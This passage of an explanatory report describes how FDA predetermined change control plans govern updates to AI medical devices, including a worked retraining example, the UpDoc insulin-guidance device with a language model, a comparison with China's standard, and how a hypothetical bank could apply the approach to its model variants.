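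A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes an alternative for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. This resembles the EU's exemption for planned changes.

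A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some hospitals or patients.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass criteria, and how the manufacturer will update the device and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

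The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### One change, from plan to release

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

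The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 92% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of less than 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on 1,500 recorded episodes that it didn't use for training. The new version misses 15 episodes that the original caught and catches 12 that the original missed, a net loss of 0.2 points. Under the margin formula for the bank's release gate, the upper limit of the loss is about 0.8 points, so the new version passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the label, tells the hospitals, records the change and releases the new version without another application. For later changes, it should test each new version against both the original and the most recent release.

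If the new version had failed, the manufacturer would have had to record the failure and keep the old version. It could repeat the test only if an investigation showed that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty cable that corrupted the recordings. This rule is much better than allowing unlimited attempts, but the manufacturer can still train and test another version, and its developers may gradually learn what the test contains. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data and lets them choose the method.

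The plan can also stop a manufacturer from using an improvement. In the FDA's example, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include a test for it.

In another example, a company makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings. It can't follow the protocol's method for deciding which answers are correct, so it uses a different one. The company then needs a new application, even though the FDA had approved the change itself. For a fine-tuned language model, replacing the judge model would be a similar departure from the protocol.

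### A plan for a device that talks to patients

At least one device that appears to use a language model has an authorised change control plan. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow their doctors' insulin instructions. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025 and authorised the plan with it (FDA, 2025). Under the clearance letter, UpDoc's maker doesn't have to notify the agency again before making a change consistent with the plan.

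In June 2026 the maker announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The law firm McGuireWoods links the announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, was less certain in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that both concerned the same product. They probably do, since the product cleared in December collects information from patients through conversation.

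Innolitics thinks the language model gathers facts such as glucose readings and passes them to fixed rules, which calculate the dose. Planned changes must leave those dosing rules and the core clinical decisions intact. This greatly reduces what a new language model could do wrong. But if a patient reports taking 12 units last night and the model records them as taken this morning, correct rules could still give the wrong dose. A protocol for changing the model should therefore test how accurately the model records what patients tell it, because a benchmark of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this error.

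According to Innolitics, the FDA's public record doesn't name UpDoc's base model or its version. News reports in 2024 linked UpDoc to GPT-4 and several Google models. If the cleared product depends on a model that another company hosts, that company could withdraw the model and force UpDoc's maker to replace it. Unless the maker had a plan that covered the replacement, it might have to apply again.

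Such plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June, and only 12 of their records mentioned a plan. Devices that use language models are harder to count because the FDA hasn't routinely labelled them. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency intends to explore ways to do so.

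### What a company with many variants could copy

| | China's standard | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The same public numbers for every service | Criteria that the manufacturer proposes for each device and the FDA reviews |
| Comparison with earlier versions | None | The original and the latest version |
| Trigger for a new test | An "important" update | Every change made under the plan |
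| Who tests | The provider or an outside agency | The manufacturer, following the agreed protocol |
| Repeated attempts | No limit | A repeat test only if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan |

China's pass mark is public, so customers know what a pass means, and a company can apply the same numbers to 40 variants without negotiating each one. But a mark that suits a general chatbot may be far too low for software that advises patients. The FDA can demand stricter criteria where mistakes are more dangerous, though it has to review every plan separately.

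The FDA doesn't fully define what counts as an important change either. For changes outside a plan, the manufacturer has to judge whether they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is difficult to judge with a language model, because even a small edit to the system prompt can change its answers. For changes within a plan, this judgment matters much less, because the manufacturer tests every new version, even those that look routine. Under China's standard, calling an update routine may mean that nobody repeats the full assessment.

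The hypothetical bank could copy the FDA's method without writing 40 separate plans. One plan could cover monthly retraining of all its customer-service adapters on the same type of chats, with the same base model and settings. The protocol would name the test sets, the judge model and the 3-point margins, and allow a repeat test only after a documented fault. The impact assessment would cover other models that depend on the adapters, such as the multilingual model the bank made by merging one of them. Any change not listed in the plan would count as important and need a separate review, which would avoid disputes over what "important" means.

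Like China, the bank should also set fixed limits that apply to every variant, including a limit on how often a variant refuses harmless questions. The bank's existing 5% cap on harmful compliance would be a better starting point than a 90% pass mark, which allows twice as many unsafe answers.

Unlike a device manufacturer, the bank has no FDA to stop it from rewriting the plan after a bad result. Its validation group, which doesn't train the variants, should take that role by approving each numbered version of the plan before testing starts. Any variant that fails should stay blocked under the version that applied when the bank tested it.
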